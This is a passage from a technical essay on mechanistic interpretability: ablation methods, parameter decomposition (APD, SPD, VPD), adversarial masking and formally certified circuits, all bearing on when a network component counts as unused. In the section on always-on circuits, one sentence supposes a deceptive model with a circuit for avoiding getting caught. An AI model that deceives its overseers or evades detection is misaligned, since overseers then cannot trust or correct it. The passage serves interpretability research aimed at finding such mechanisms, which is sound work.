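A dormant backup and a component that opposes the answer differ in their contribution in the normal run, as in McGrath and colleagues' toy networks. Here that contribution is own + γ. One neuron in layer 24 of Mistral looks much more like a backup. Its fitted values are own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, so it contributes 0.002 in the normal run, 0.095 when the core is neutral and 0.19 when the core is reversed. Ahmad and colleagues still count it as a counterweight. That term is also a little misleading for the backup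 heads in GPT-2 small, which as a group slightly favored the correct name in Gong and colleagues' normal runs.

The method of removal may matter here too. Head 10.6 tripled its contribution when Gong and colleagues zeroed all three name-movers, but had no reliable slope when Ahmad and colleagues swapped two of them. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that are normally inactive and turn on only after an ablation.

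### Units that are already silent

If a unit's activation on x is 0, zeroing it can't change anything. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0 on x and 3 on the partner, the midpoint is 1.5, and zeroing the neuron gives a dose of +1 on the dose scale, which is the normal run. Gradient times activation is also 0 for such a unit. Someone could test every silent unit in a network this way and find them all irrelevant without learning anything.

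A neuron that is off can still affect the output. For example, a network might answer questions about people unless a neuron that detects unfamiliar names is on. When the question is about someone famous, the neuron is off and the network answers. If we replace the neuron's value with its value from a question about an unknown person, the network declines to answer. The answer therefore depends on the neuron being off, and we can discover this only by using a replacement value from an input where it is on.

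Some popular tools leave out silent units from the start. One is *circuit-tracer*, open-source software for a method that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025. The method describes a model's computation in terms of features, most of which are zero on any given prompt, and calculates the direct effect of each nonzero feature on the other features and on the output. A silent feature would score zero anyway, because the method multiplies a connection's strength by the activation of the feature it starts from.

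The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that this assumes only active features are involved, and that the assumption can fail when one feature suppresses another. They found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku much like the imaginary network. Features for being unable to answer are on by default, and features for familiar names turn them off. The graphs are still useful for tracing what produced an output, but a feature's absence from the graph is not evidence that its inactivity was irrelevant.

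### One set of neurons, three ablations

How much does the choice of ablation matter in a larger model? Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, investigated whether language models use separate neurons for different kinds of thinking. They used attribution patching to pick the 0.1% of neurons that seemed most important for one task, then ablated them while the model did a different task. In Qwen2.5-32B, they did this with three replacement values. These are the average drops in accuracy, in percentage points, when the two tasks came from the same domain:

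| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Ablating the same neurons lowered accuracy on tasks from other domains by only 0.4 to 3.6 points. Accuracy fell more within each domain than across domains under all three ablations, so the general finding of specialization doesn't depend on the method.

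The size of the effect depends on what replaces the neurons' values. If we called neurons relevant when ablating them lowered performance by at least 5 points, the physical-reasoning neurons would be relevant under counterfactual ablation but not under zero or mean ablation. Han and colleagues explain that a counterfactual value pushes the model toward the wrong answer, while zero and the mean only remove information. The counterfactual test is also somewhat favored, because attribution patching selected the neurons by estimating the effect of that kind of replacement. Neither zero nor mean ablation consistently has the larger effect.

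### Patching a component and deleting its weights

Researchers often treat patching and deletion as two ways to measure the same thing. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows why they can disagree even without any self-repair. Suppose the sign of a score decides the answer, and component i adds β_i · a_i(x) to the score. Then

change from patching = β_i · (a_i(x′) − a_i(x))

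change from deletion = −β_i · a_i(x).

Patching measures the difference between the component's activations on two inputs, while deletion measures its activation level on one of them. Either measurement can be large when the other is small.

Suppose a score is the sum of two components. On x both are −0.5, so the score is −1, and on x′ both are 1, so the score is 2. Patching either component's value from x′ into the run on x raises the score to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the answer. Deleting either component instead raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, the patch is a dose of −1 and the deletion is only +0.33.

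Khemais proves that, for a single component on a given input, deleting a direction from its output weights has exactly the same effect as deleting it from its activation. In five small trained networks, the two effects never differed by more than 0.000008 logits. The disagreement therefore does not arise because one method edits activations and the other edits weights. For a claim about one input, the replacement value matters. The weight edit also applies to every other input, which matters to a developer who wants to remove a capability.

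Khemais also found the disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up the value that goes with a key. A marker showed whether the key was plain or in code. Patching the output of the first MLP layer from one format to the other changed the top answer 85% of the time. Deleting a few directions from that layer's weights still left 57% of the answers correct. Nearly all the errors came from treating coded keys as plain, so the network had lost the decoding step but could still look up values.

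When Khemais ablated one attention head in another of these networks, the network decoded the key on 93% of the test inputs whose keys were already plain. With the MLP in the same layer ablated as well, the network got 99.7% of the plain keys right but read 97.7% of the coded keys literally. If we had only ablated the two together and looked at plain keys, we would have concluded that neither mattered for them, even though ablating the head alone made nearly all of those answers wrong.

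## Predicting “her” in a small language model: six components or 150

In Khemais's last example, ablating two parts together hid the importance of one of them. A researcher who removes thousands of supposedly unused parts at once can make the same mistake. Parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler pieces, began in 2025 with a test of this kind, and its developers have since tightened the test twice. Along the way, they found a good example of a few parts that can produce an output by themselves even though many others matter too.

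### Splitting a weight matrix

We can write any weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each u and each v is a list of numbers. When one of these terms receives an activation vector a, it computes the dot product of v and a, which is a single number, and adds that multiple of u to the layer's output. It reads one direction and writes another. Each term is a component, since we can scale it up or down without touching the others. (The papers call these terms subcomponents and keep "component" for groups of them that work together.)

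There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed looking for a split in which the components add up to the original weights, each component is as simple as possible, and the network needs only a few of them on any given input. To use their example, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in one component, deleting that component should change the output on prompts that use the fact and on no others, even if the component spans many neurons and layers.

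### Three tests for "unused"

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), uses gradients to score every component on every input. It keeps the components with the highest scores, deletes the rest, and trains the ones it kept to reproduce the network's output. APD therefore counts a component as unused if its gradient score is low. Braun and colleagues explain that exact scores would require a run for every combination of ablations, or more than 10³⁰ runs for 100 components. But a component that matters can have a gradient of zero, and the researcher has to decide in advance how many components to keep.

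Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dropped the gradients for these reasons. Under their method, SPD, a component is unused on an input if we can delete all of it or any fraction of it, alone or along with any other unused components, and still get the same output. Each component gets a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which limits how much of it we may remove. The method multiplies the component by a mask

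m = g + (1 − g) · r,

where r is any number from 0 to 1, so m lies in the range [g, 1]. A component with g = 1 always stays whole, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear. If W(m) stands for the masked weights, the requirement is

f(x; W(m)) ≈ f(x; W) for every choice of r,

with a separate r for each component.

Partial ablation makes this stricter than it may look. In the earlier example, a(1 − a) at a = 1, deleting the unit has no effect, but shrinking it partway changes the output, so g must be 1. For the saturated unit, 1 − ReLU(1 − a) at a = 2, the output stays at 1 as long as m is at least 0.5, so g = 0.5.

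Nobody can try every r, so SPD draws random ones during training and minimizes a reconstruction loss,

L = average of D(f(x; W), f(x; W(m))),

where D measures how far apart two outputs are. For language models, D is the KL divergence. This loss alone would allow every g to be 1, so a second loss adds up the importances, each raised to a power p, and penalizes the total. Training adjusts the components together with a separate network that predicts g. A causal importance is therefore a prediction about what we can ablate, and it can be wrong.

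Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that random masks can badly underestimate the worst case. Suppose 1,000 components all have g = 0, and half of them raise a logit by 0.01 while the other half lower it by 0.01, so they cancel in the normal run. Random masks typically shift the logit by only about 0.09, because most of the errors cancel. But deleting only the components that lower the logit would shift it by 5.

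Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an adversary, an optimizer that adjusts the r values by gradient ascent to maximize the reconstruction loss.

| Method | What marks a component as unused | What training does to the unused components |
|---|---|---|
| APD | low gradient score | deletes them all together |
| SPD | low predicted g | shrinks each by a random amount |
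| VPD | low predicted g | shrinks them by random amounts and by amounts chosen to do damage |

Deleting a component is a zero ablation, so ablating weights fixes the replacement value at zero. It is therefore only partly true that the method requires no choice of replacement value, which Bushnaq and colleagues count as an advantage. The masks also never reverse a component or make it larger than normal, as a patch from another input might. An importance of 0 is thus a weaker result than strong irrelevance, which covers every value.

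### Why removing everything at once is too easy

Suppose component A adds 3 to a logit and component B subtracts 3 from it. If we delete both, the output stays the same, so if we only tested deleting them together, we would conclude that both are unused. But deleting either one alone shifts the logit by 3, so under the mask rule, both must have an importance of 1.

The weaker test has a bigger problem, which Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate with a fake decomposition. For each training example, we make up a component that gives the right output on that example, and we call it important only there. Then we add one leftover component that is never important and makes the components sum to the original weights. We can do this without looking inside the model, since the components are a lookup table of its answers.

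A network with a single weight, f(x) = 2x, illustrates this. Its training inputs are 1 and 2. We give each input its own component with a weight of 2 and give the leftover component a weight of −2, so the three weights still sum to 2.

| Components left on | Weight | Output on x = 1 | Output on x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three (the original network) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The first only | 2 | 2 | 4 |
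| The second only | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The first and second | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| The first and the leftover | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decomposition adds up correctly, needs one component per input, and reproduces both outputs when we delete everything else. It still misdescribes the network, which uses its only weight on both inputs. On x = 1, the second component and the leftover are supposed to be unused, but leaving either of them on changes the answer (last two rows).

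Requiring every combination to work also lets us combine explanations of single inputs. Let S₁ be the set of important components on input x₁, and S₂ the set on x₂. If S₁ works on x₁ whatever we do with the other components, it must also work when we leave on the members of S₂. The same is true the other way around, so

f(x₁; S₁) ≈ f(x₁; S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂; S₂) ≈ f(x₂; S₁ ∪ S₂),

where f(x; S) is the output with only the components in S left on. The lookup table fails this too, because the union of its first two components doubles both outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to start with single prompts, combine them into explanations of narrow tasks, and eventually explain the whole model.

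### The princess and her crown

They tested VPD on a four-layer language model they had trained themselves, with 67 million parameters, about 28 million outside the embeddings. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 were ever noticeably important. On average, 205 were important at each token position. With only those components left on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. So the decomposition is a rough description of the model as a whole, not just of its behavior on single prompts.

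In the prompt "The princess lost her crown," the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost." Many of the components that are important on this prompt help predict other tokens, so Bushnaq and colleagues froze the components and searched for a smaller set that keeps "her" likely. They ended with six components when the set only had to work with all the others deleted, and with 150 when it also had to work under random and adversarial masks.

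| Components kept | "her" with the rest deleted | "her" with the rest randomly ablated | "her" with the rest adversarially ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six components carry information that the subject is female. Two of these respond to "princess" in the first layer's MLP, and the other two move the information forward to "lost" through attention in the last layer. The remaining two, in the third layer's MLP, detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The six components also work on a slightly different prompt, "The lady lost her crown." At least one of them matters in the full model, because deleting the last-layer component that writes the information at "lost" changes the top prediction to "his."

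Bushnaq and colleagues explain why these six components can be enough even though the others matter. The six don't suppress other computations that would predict different words, but deleting everything else removes those computations too, so they no longer need to be suppressed.

Suppose the six components give "her" a logit of 2, and the only alternative is "the." Component C adds 5 to the logit of "the," and component D subtracts 5 from it.

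| Left on | Logit of "her" | Logit of "the" | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six, C and D | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| The six | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| The six and C | 2 | 5 | 5% |
| The six and D | 2 | −5 | 99.9% |

The six components alone predict "her" as well as the full network does, but the prediction collapses if we remove D but keep C. A set that can withstand an adversary therefore has to include D. With D included, deleting C makes "her" almost certain, which may be why the actual set of 150 components raises its probability from 0.586 to 1.000.

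C shows why the 150 may not include everything relevant. Removing C from the full toy network changes the output a lot, yet the search would leave it out. The search is optimized for a high probability of "her," not one close to the original 0.586, so nothing in its objective favors keeping a component that makes "her" less likely. Bushnaq and colleagues mention that the search can instead match the model's whole distribution at that position. That would be the better target for a claim that a component had no effect on the prediction.

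The problem also appears in another of their examples, without an adversary turning components on and off in ways no real input would. They gave the model a prompt that opens an angle bracket and lists u and v, and the model assigned a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket. When they deleted the components that write the second attention layer's output at the last position, the probability fell to 0.015. They then deleted the same components from a stripped-down model, which had only the 158 components that an adversarial search had kept for this prompt, and the probability stayed at about 1.000. Someone who tested only the stripped-down model would conclude that this attention output doesn't matter.

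The difference between six and 150 is partly due to settings, since the search that found six components penalized importance about eleven times as heavily as the one that found 150. On the bracket prompt, the penalty was only twice as heavy and the sets still had 14 and 158 components, so the adversary probably accounts for most of the difference. Random masks don't seem to be a good substitute for an adversary. A search that used them instead found 14 components for the princess prompt, and adversarial ablation of the rest again reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005.

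The 150 components aren't a complete account either. The adversary still lowers the probability from 0.586 to 0.443 after only four optimization steps, and a longer attack might lower it further.

For "The prince lost his crown," the adversarial search kept 160 components, 95 of which also appear in the princess set at the same positions. The shared components include those that detect the verb, but not those that carry the information that the subject is female. If both sets were fully robust, their union of 215 components would predict "her" on the princess prompt and "his" on the prince prompt.

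The prince prompt also has a six-component set. Running the princess prompt with only those six components gives "his," and most of them respond in both male and female contexts, so the model may predict a male pronoun unless a female signal is present. If so, an explanation of "his" might have to mention the absence of that signal, as with the silent neuron in the last section.

### Active but unimportant

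A component can respond strongly to an input without being important for the output. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the response separately, as

local activation = ‖u‖ · (v · a),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. This is how much the component writes into its layer's output, and later layers may cancel or ignore it. Causal importance concerns the final output instead.

In the sentence "I'd like to do something like this," for example, one of the verb components has an activation of 12.7 on "do" and 19.1 on the first "like," with an importance of 1 on both. On the second "like," which isn't a verb, its activation is 2.9 and its importance is 0. If "used" meant having a nonzero activation, the component would count as used all three times. Networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and many components respond a little to unrelated inputs.

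When a component has an importance of 0, the mechanism around it can still be active. Christensen and Smith (2025) point out in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* that an attention head may have no important components in the two matrices that set its attention weights. If we delete all of those components, the head's scores become 0, softmax spreads its attention evenly over the available positions, and the head still moves information from them. The zero importances show only that uniform attention was good enough on this input.

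### What the adversary can't touch

The adversary can ablate a component only as far as its importance allows. In the both-on network, where A and B can each turn on Y, suppose we give A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0. The adversary can't ablate A, so Y stays on whatever happens to B. Swapping the two importances works equally well. Both solutions incur a smaller importance penalty than giving each component an importance of 1, so training will tend to mark one of the two as unused, and nothing about the network determines which.

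The "any combination of ablations" definition counts both redundant components as relevant, but VPD ablates only combinations of the components it calls unused and leaves the important ones on. It can therefore miss the same redundancy that makes the but-for test fail, though it will still keep one of the two components.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, warn that a decomposition could lose redundant mechanisms in this way and consider the problem unsolved. When redundancy is only partial, the method may still find all the parts. Christensen and Smith applied SPD to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one of them "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball." To lower the probability of "basketball" as far as they could, they had to suppress one component that responds to the first name and another that responds to the last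 name.

The method relies on different inputs needing different components, so circuits that are active on almost every token are also a problem for it. These may include some of the circuits that matter most for safety, such as one that a deceptive model uses to avoid getting caught. If two circuits in the same matrix are important on every input, the penalty does not push training to separate them, and many different splits will score equally well. Nobody could then show that one of the circuits was irrelevant on some input, because it would be mixed with the other in components that always count as important.

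The developers accept this for circuits that are always on, but they reply that VPD can find individual components that nearly every token needs, such as a pair that makes the model attend to the previous token. They also expect that training could in principle separate two circuits if each is sometimes off while the other is on, because separating them would lower the loss. It is less clear whether training would succeed in practice.

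Different training runs also produce different components. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched the components from two runs as closely as they could, the average cosine similarity (which is 1 for identical directions) was 0.48 for the directions that components write and 0.52 for those they read. Untrained components scored 0.13. The researchers suggest that there may be many equally good decompositions. If so, "this component was unused" applies to one particular way of splitting the weights, and a second run might have no corresponding component.

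### Trying it on other models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, ran VPD on single matrices from larger models. They showed a language model four passages on which a component was important and one from a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. It was right 20% of the time for VPD's components in Gemma 2 2B, which is no better than guessing, and 62% of the time for components from their own method. They also tested the ablation losses in their method but left them out because the effects were mixed or negative.

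This result counts against VPD as a way to find understandable components in larger models. It is weaker evidence about the definition of "unused," because a component can be hard to interpret and still be safe to ablate. Cao and colleagues think part of the difficulty is that VPD learns only from the final output, which is far from the matrix in question. VPD improved when they also trained it to reproduce that matrix's own output, but it still did worse than their method.

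The compute required is another obstacle to scaling. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts the importances has roughly 500 million parameters, several times as many as the model being decomposed. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing only the parts of the model needed for a chosen set of inputs.

Vigouroux and Sharkey did this for a 12-layer model and two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as," which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd." A decomposition trained on only these two prompts reproduced the model's outputs on them, but ablating its components disrupted the model on unrelated text. Two prompts use only a small part of what each matrix can do, so many different ways of splitting the matrices into components fit them equally well.

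They solved this by also training on ordinary text and adding a catch-all component to each matrix for everything the two prompts don't need. They could then erase both completions and leave the model's behavior on other text almost unchanged. They could also make the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np" by swapping what a few components write. The swap is stronger evidence than the ablations that the components are real, because the training did not optimize for components that could be swapped.

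### How much robustness to demand

VPD's importances withstand a short attack but not a long one. Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary search for harmful masks over 128 text passages and measured the altered model's KL divergence from the original. For scale, the last column shows the probability an altered model would give a token if the original were certain of it and the divergence at that token equaled the average.

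| Adversarial steps | KL divergence | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 44% |
| 40 | 1.35 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.84 | 2% |
| 160 | 25.3 | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| 320 | 40.2 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

So ablating some combinations of only "unimportant" components can completely wreck the model. Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, writes in its *Paper Summary* that searching for such combinations helps ensure that these components "are truly irrelevant." The search does help, but the table shows that VPD is still far from ensuring this. Bushnaq and colleagues say they would like much more robustness and think they can get it with a better adversary.

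They don't want complete robustness, though. Networks seem to pack many circuits into the same neurons, and circuits that aren't needed on an input still add a little noise, which is harmless because it mostly cancels. An adversary free to choose any masks could keep all the noise that pushes in one direction and delete the rest, as in the example with 1,000 components. Every idle circuit might then count as important, and the explanation of even a simple prediction would include most of the network.

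To prevent this, they make the adversary use the same r values on every passage in a batch. Noise varies between passages, so a single set of masks can't exploit it in all of them, but it can still exploit a systematic fault like the lookup table. This doesn't work for the princess prompt, which is only one passage. For that prompt, they let the adversary attack only the components that were originally important, and they ablate the others at random. The figure of 0.443 therefore depends on the original importances being right.

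The rule may also be too strict for components that always work together. It requires the output to be preserved when each one is ablated separately, even if they form a single mechanism.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't have a general answer for how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which ablations someone might perform, and on which inputs. For example, a developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology might delete the components that are important only in biological contexts. That choice isn't tuned to the noise in any other text, so it doesn't matter much if a tuned choice would do damage there.

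This seems right for editing a model, but it is less satisfactory for claiming that a mechanism played no part in a particular output, because the developer's plans don't change what happened in that run. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the idle circuits are "somewhat involved" in computing the output, and that leaving them out makes an explanation shorter but not completely faithful. As with the tolerance ε, whoever makes the claim has to decide how much involvement to ignore, and should report that limit with the result.

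The result also depends on how long the adversarial search runs. A search that finds no harmful replacement value in 20 steps might still find one in 320. Ruling this out requires a proof that no replacement value in a given range changes the output, which researchers have managed for some small networks.

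## Circuits checked by proof, and parts that belong to no minimal sufficient set

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a network so small that we can list every set of parts that reproduces its output. It has six parts and two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. The output is the XOR (⊕) of the six parts, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

| Part | What it computes | Value on the input (0, 1) |
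|---|---|---|
| v1 | x2 | 1 |
| v2 and v3 | x1 | 0 |
| v4 and v5 | x1 ⊕ x2 | 1 |
| v6 | x2 ⊕ x2 | 0 |

The two copies of x1 cancel, the two copies of x1 ⊕ x2 cancel, and v6 is always 0. That leaves v1, so the output always equals x2. Here, ablating a part sets it to 0, and a circuit is sufficient if it gives the right output on all four inputs when everything else is ablated.

The smallest sufficient circuit is {v1}. But {v2, v4} is also sufficient, because x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2. Neither v2 nor v4 is sufficient alone. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 are sufficient, and five of those contain no smaller sufficient circuit: {v1}, {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4} and {v3, v5}. v6 is the only part that is in none of the five.

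Ablating any one of v1 to v5 in the full network makes the output wrong on some inputs. For example, without v2 the output is x1 ⊕ x2, which is wrong whenever x1 is 1. Someone who found {v1} and called the other five parts irrelevant would therefore be wrong about v2 to v5.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit. A sufficient circuit is

- quasi-minimal if there is at least one part whose removal breaks it;
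- locally minimal if removing any single part breaks it;
- subset-minimal if removing any group of parts breaks it;
- cardinally minimal if no sufficient circuit has fewer parts.

A minimal sufficient set, as defined at the start, is a subset-minimal circuit.

| Circuit | Quasi-minimal | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Cardinally minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six parts | yes | no | no | no |
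| {v1, v2, v3} | yes | yes | no | no |
| {v2, v4} | yes | yes | yes | no |
| {v1} | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The circuit {v1, v2, v3} breaks if we remove any one part, but if we remove both v2 and v3, v1 alone still gives the right output. Hadad and colleagues present {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. This seems to be a mistake, because removing any one part breaks the circuit, so it is locally minimal by their own definition. The full network is a better example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, because it still works without v6.

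None of the four definitions justifies calling the omitted parts irrelevant, because they all describe the parts in the circuit. Even {v1}, which meets all four, omits parts that the full network depends on.

We could instead collect all the subset-minimal circuits and call a part irrelevant if it is in none of them. This gives a sensible answer for the six-part network, but it fails if we delete v4 and v5. The output is then v1 ⊕ v2 ⊕ v3, which still equals x2, and the only minimal sufficient set is {v1}. Ablating v2 alone changes the output to x1 ⊕ x2, even though v2 is not in that set.

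Adding a part to a working circuit can break it, as when {v1} works and {v1, v2} doesn't. A test for sufficiency is monotonic if any circuit containing a sufficient circuit is also sufficient. With a monotonic test, adding or removing a part that is in no minimal sufficient set never changes whether a circuit passes. To see why, suppose that a circuit passes with part c and fails without it. The passing circuit contains a minimal sufficient circuit. If that minimal circuit didn't include c, the larger circuit would still contain it after c was removed, and would still pass. So c must be in the minimal circuit.

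Unlike ordinary zero ablation, the mask rule from the last section is monotonic in this sense, because it requires the important components to work whether the others are on or off.

### The same network on one input

The results change again if the claim is only about the input (0, 1). The correct output is 1, and v1, v4 and v5 can each produce it alone, so the minimal sufficient sets are {v1}, {v4} and {v5}. Now v2 is in none of them and, like the silent units described earlier, looks irrelevant under every combination of zero ablations.

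But setting v2 to 1 flips the output to 0, and v2 is 1 whenever x1 is 1. Setting v6 to 1 would also flip the output, but no input gives v6 that value. Neither part is strongly irrelevant, but only v2 could cause an error if it took its value from another input. To tell them apart, we need a test that covers every value a part can reach.

### Proving that the replacement doesn't matter

Hadad and colleagues call a circuit patching-robust if it works with every replacement that the rest of the network can supply from some range of inputs. Let R be everything outside the circuit, x the original input and z another input. The requirement is

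|f(x; R := a_R(z)) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every z in the range,

where δ is the tolerance. In their experiments on image classifiers, f is the logit of the correct class, and the range contains all images that differ from x by at most ε in each pixel value.

There are infinitely many such images, so trying them one by one can't establish this. The adversarial search from the last section takes less compute, but it can't establish this either. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on what a network can output over a whole range of inputs.

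The verifier receives two linked copies of the network. The first copy runs on z. The second runs on x but takes the activations of everything outside the circuit from the first. The verifier then tries to prove that the second copy's logit stays within δ of the original for every allowed z.

Suppose, for example, that a neuron outside the circuit computes ReLU(2z − 1) from the value z of one pixel and adds three times its activation to the logit. If z is between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2z − 1 is between −0.2 and 0.2, so the activation is between 0 and 0.2 and the neuron adds between 0 and 0.6 to the logit. At x = 0.5 the neuron is off, so replacing its activation with one from this range moves the logit by at most 0.6.

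In a bigger network these limits become looser with each layer. The verifier can tighten them by splitting the problem into cases, and it continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues started with the full network and worked backward from the output, removing a component only if the verifier proved that the remaining circuit still passed. For comparison, they ran the same search with zero and mean ablation, testing only the sampled images, and then used the verifier to check whether the resulting circuits were patching-robust. The components were neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and image filters for CIFAR-10 (small photographs), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (runway images).

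| Dataset | Components | Size, zero | Robust, zero | Size, mean | Robust, mean | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 90 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 3 minutes |

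The certified circuits are all robust because the search accepts only removals that the verifier has proved safe. More importantly, they are about the same size as the circuits from zero and mean ablation. Many of those circuits left out the wrong components, even though a similarly small robust circuit existed.

The proofs are slow, however, whereas the ordinary searches took less than half a second. The percentages also exclude circuits on which the verifier timed out, which were 31% of cases for CIFAR-10 and 12% for MNIST. These networks are tiny by current standards, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

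A circuit can also stop matching the network when their shared input changes slightly. When Hadad and colleagues tested this with zero ablation, the circuits from ordinary searches stayed within the tolerance on all nearby images only 9.5% to 46.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits always did, and had only a few more components. On MNIST, they averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for the circuits from ordinary searches.

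### What the proofs leave open

Testing "every reachable replacement" is a weaker check than it sounds, because the replacements come from images that look almost identical to the original. A neuron that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 may have nearly the same activation on all of them. Replacing its activation would then make little difference, so the circuit could leave the neuron out even though it helps decide the answer. If ε were 0, every replacement would equal the original value, and a circuit with no components would pass.

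The results for MNIST depend strongly on this choice. The average certified circuit had 11.3 neurons with ε = 0.005, 17.0 with ε = 0.01, and 23.2 with ε = 0.05. The number of neurons we could leave out therefore falls from about 23 to about 11 as the range grows. In a separate experiment that allowed the logit to change by 2, one run certified an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded from their results.

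Another gap arises because the replacements for all the parts outside the circuit come from the same z. In the XOR network, if the circuit is {v1}, then v2 and v3 always receive equal values and cancel, as do v4 and v5, so the circuit passes even if z can be any of the four inputs. But if we took v2's value from an input where x1 is 1 and v3's value from one where x1 is 0, the output would flip. The proof shows that the other parts don't matter as a group when their values come from one input, which is weaker than showing that v2 doesn't matter.

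This test isn't monotonic either. The circuit {v1, v2} fails because v2 takes its value from x while v3 takes its value from z, so they no longer always cancel.

Hadad and colleagues prove that the test becomes monotonic under three conditions. The circuit must work across a range of inputs and a range of replacements, the range of replacements must include the range of inputs, and any activations that the network can reach separately must also be reachable together. When these conditions hold, the search described above always ends with a subset-minimal circuit.

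The experiments on minimality used a slightly wider range for replacements than for inputs. The condition on combinations is much harder to meet. In the XOR network, v2 = 1 and v3 = 0 can each occur, but never together. Neurons that respond to the same image will also rarely vary independently.

Monotonicity also lets us use blocking sets, which are sets of parts whose removal breaks the network. In the both-on network from earlier, the minimal sufficient sets are {A} and {B}, and the only blocking set is {A, B}. Every sufficient circuit must include at least one member of every blocking set, so the size of the smallest set that does this is a lower limit on the size of any sufficient circuit. Hadad and colleagues calculated such limits for MNIST, and some of their certified circuits matched these limits exactly.

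### How hard the search is

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation such searches need in the worst case. Their results apply to networks made of ordinary layers of neurons, and their basic definition of sufficiency uses zero ablation.

| Question | Difficulty for one input |
|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-complete |
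| Can ablating at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete |
| Is the output the same after every ablation of up to k neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | fast |

No known method is fast in every case for any of the first four, as with Halpern's test for causes. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow. Finding a small sufficient circuit for all inputs is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit requires ruling out an error on every input.

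The second and third questions show why irrelevance is harder to establish than relevance. One run is enough to show that ablating a particular group of neurons changes the output, but showing that no group does may require testing them all. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this is manageable when the chosen group is small.

A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit quickly. Suppose we ablate the neurons one at a time, in any order, leaving each one ablated. The network works with none ablated and presumably fails with all of them ablated, so at some point ablating one more neuron breaks what is left. Testing the halfway point shows which half to search next, and with a million neurons this takes about 20 tests. However, the resulting circuit may still contain many parts it doesn't need.

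Adolfi and colleagues think that popular circuit searches, which remove one component at a time, find circuits of this kind. That would explain why the circuits are useful but often not minimal. These are worst-case results, so trained networks might have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say the evidence so far is against it.

### Irrelevant input features

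Researchers who use logic to explain classifiers define irrelevance similarly for input features. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva consider sets of features that, when held at their actual values, keep the prediction the same whatever values the other features take. Such a set is an abductive explanation if no smaller set within it also guarantees the prediction. A feature is irrelevant if it is in no abductive explanation.

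This test is always monotonic, because holding more features fixed can't undo a guarantee. So the problem with {v1} and {v1, v2} doesn't arise.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by the same researchers, gives the example of a classifier with four features that are each 0 or 1. The classifier outputs 1 if x4 is 1 and exactly two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), it outputs 0.

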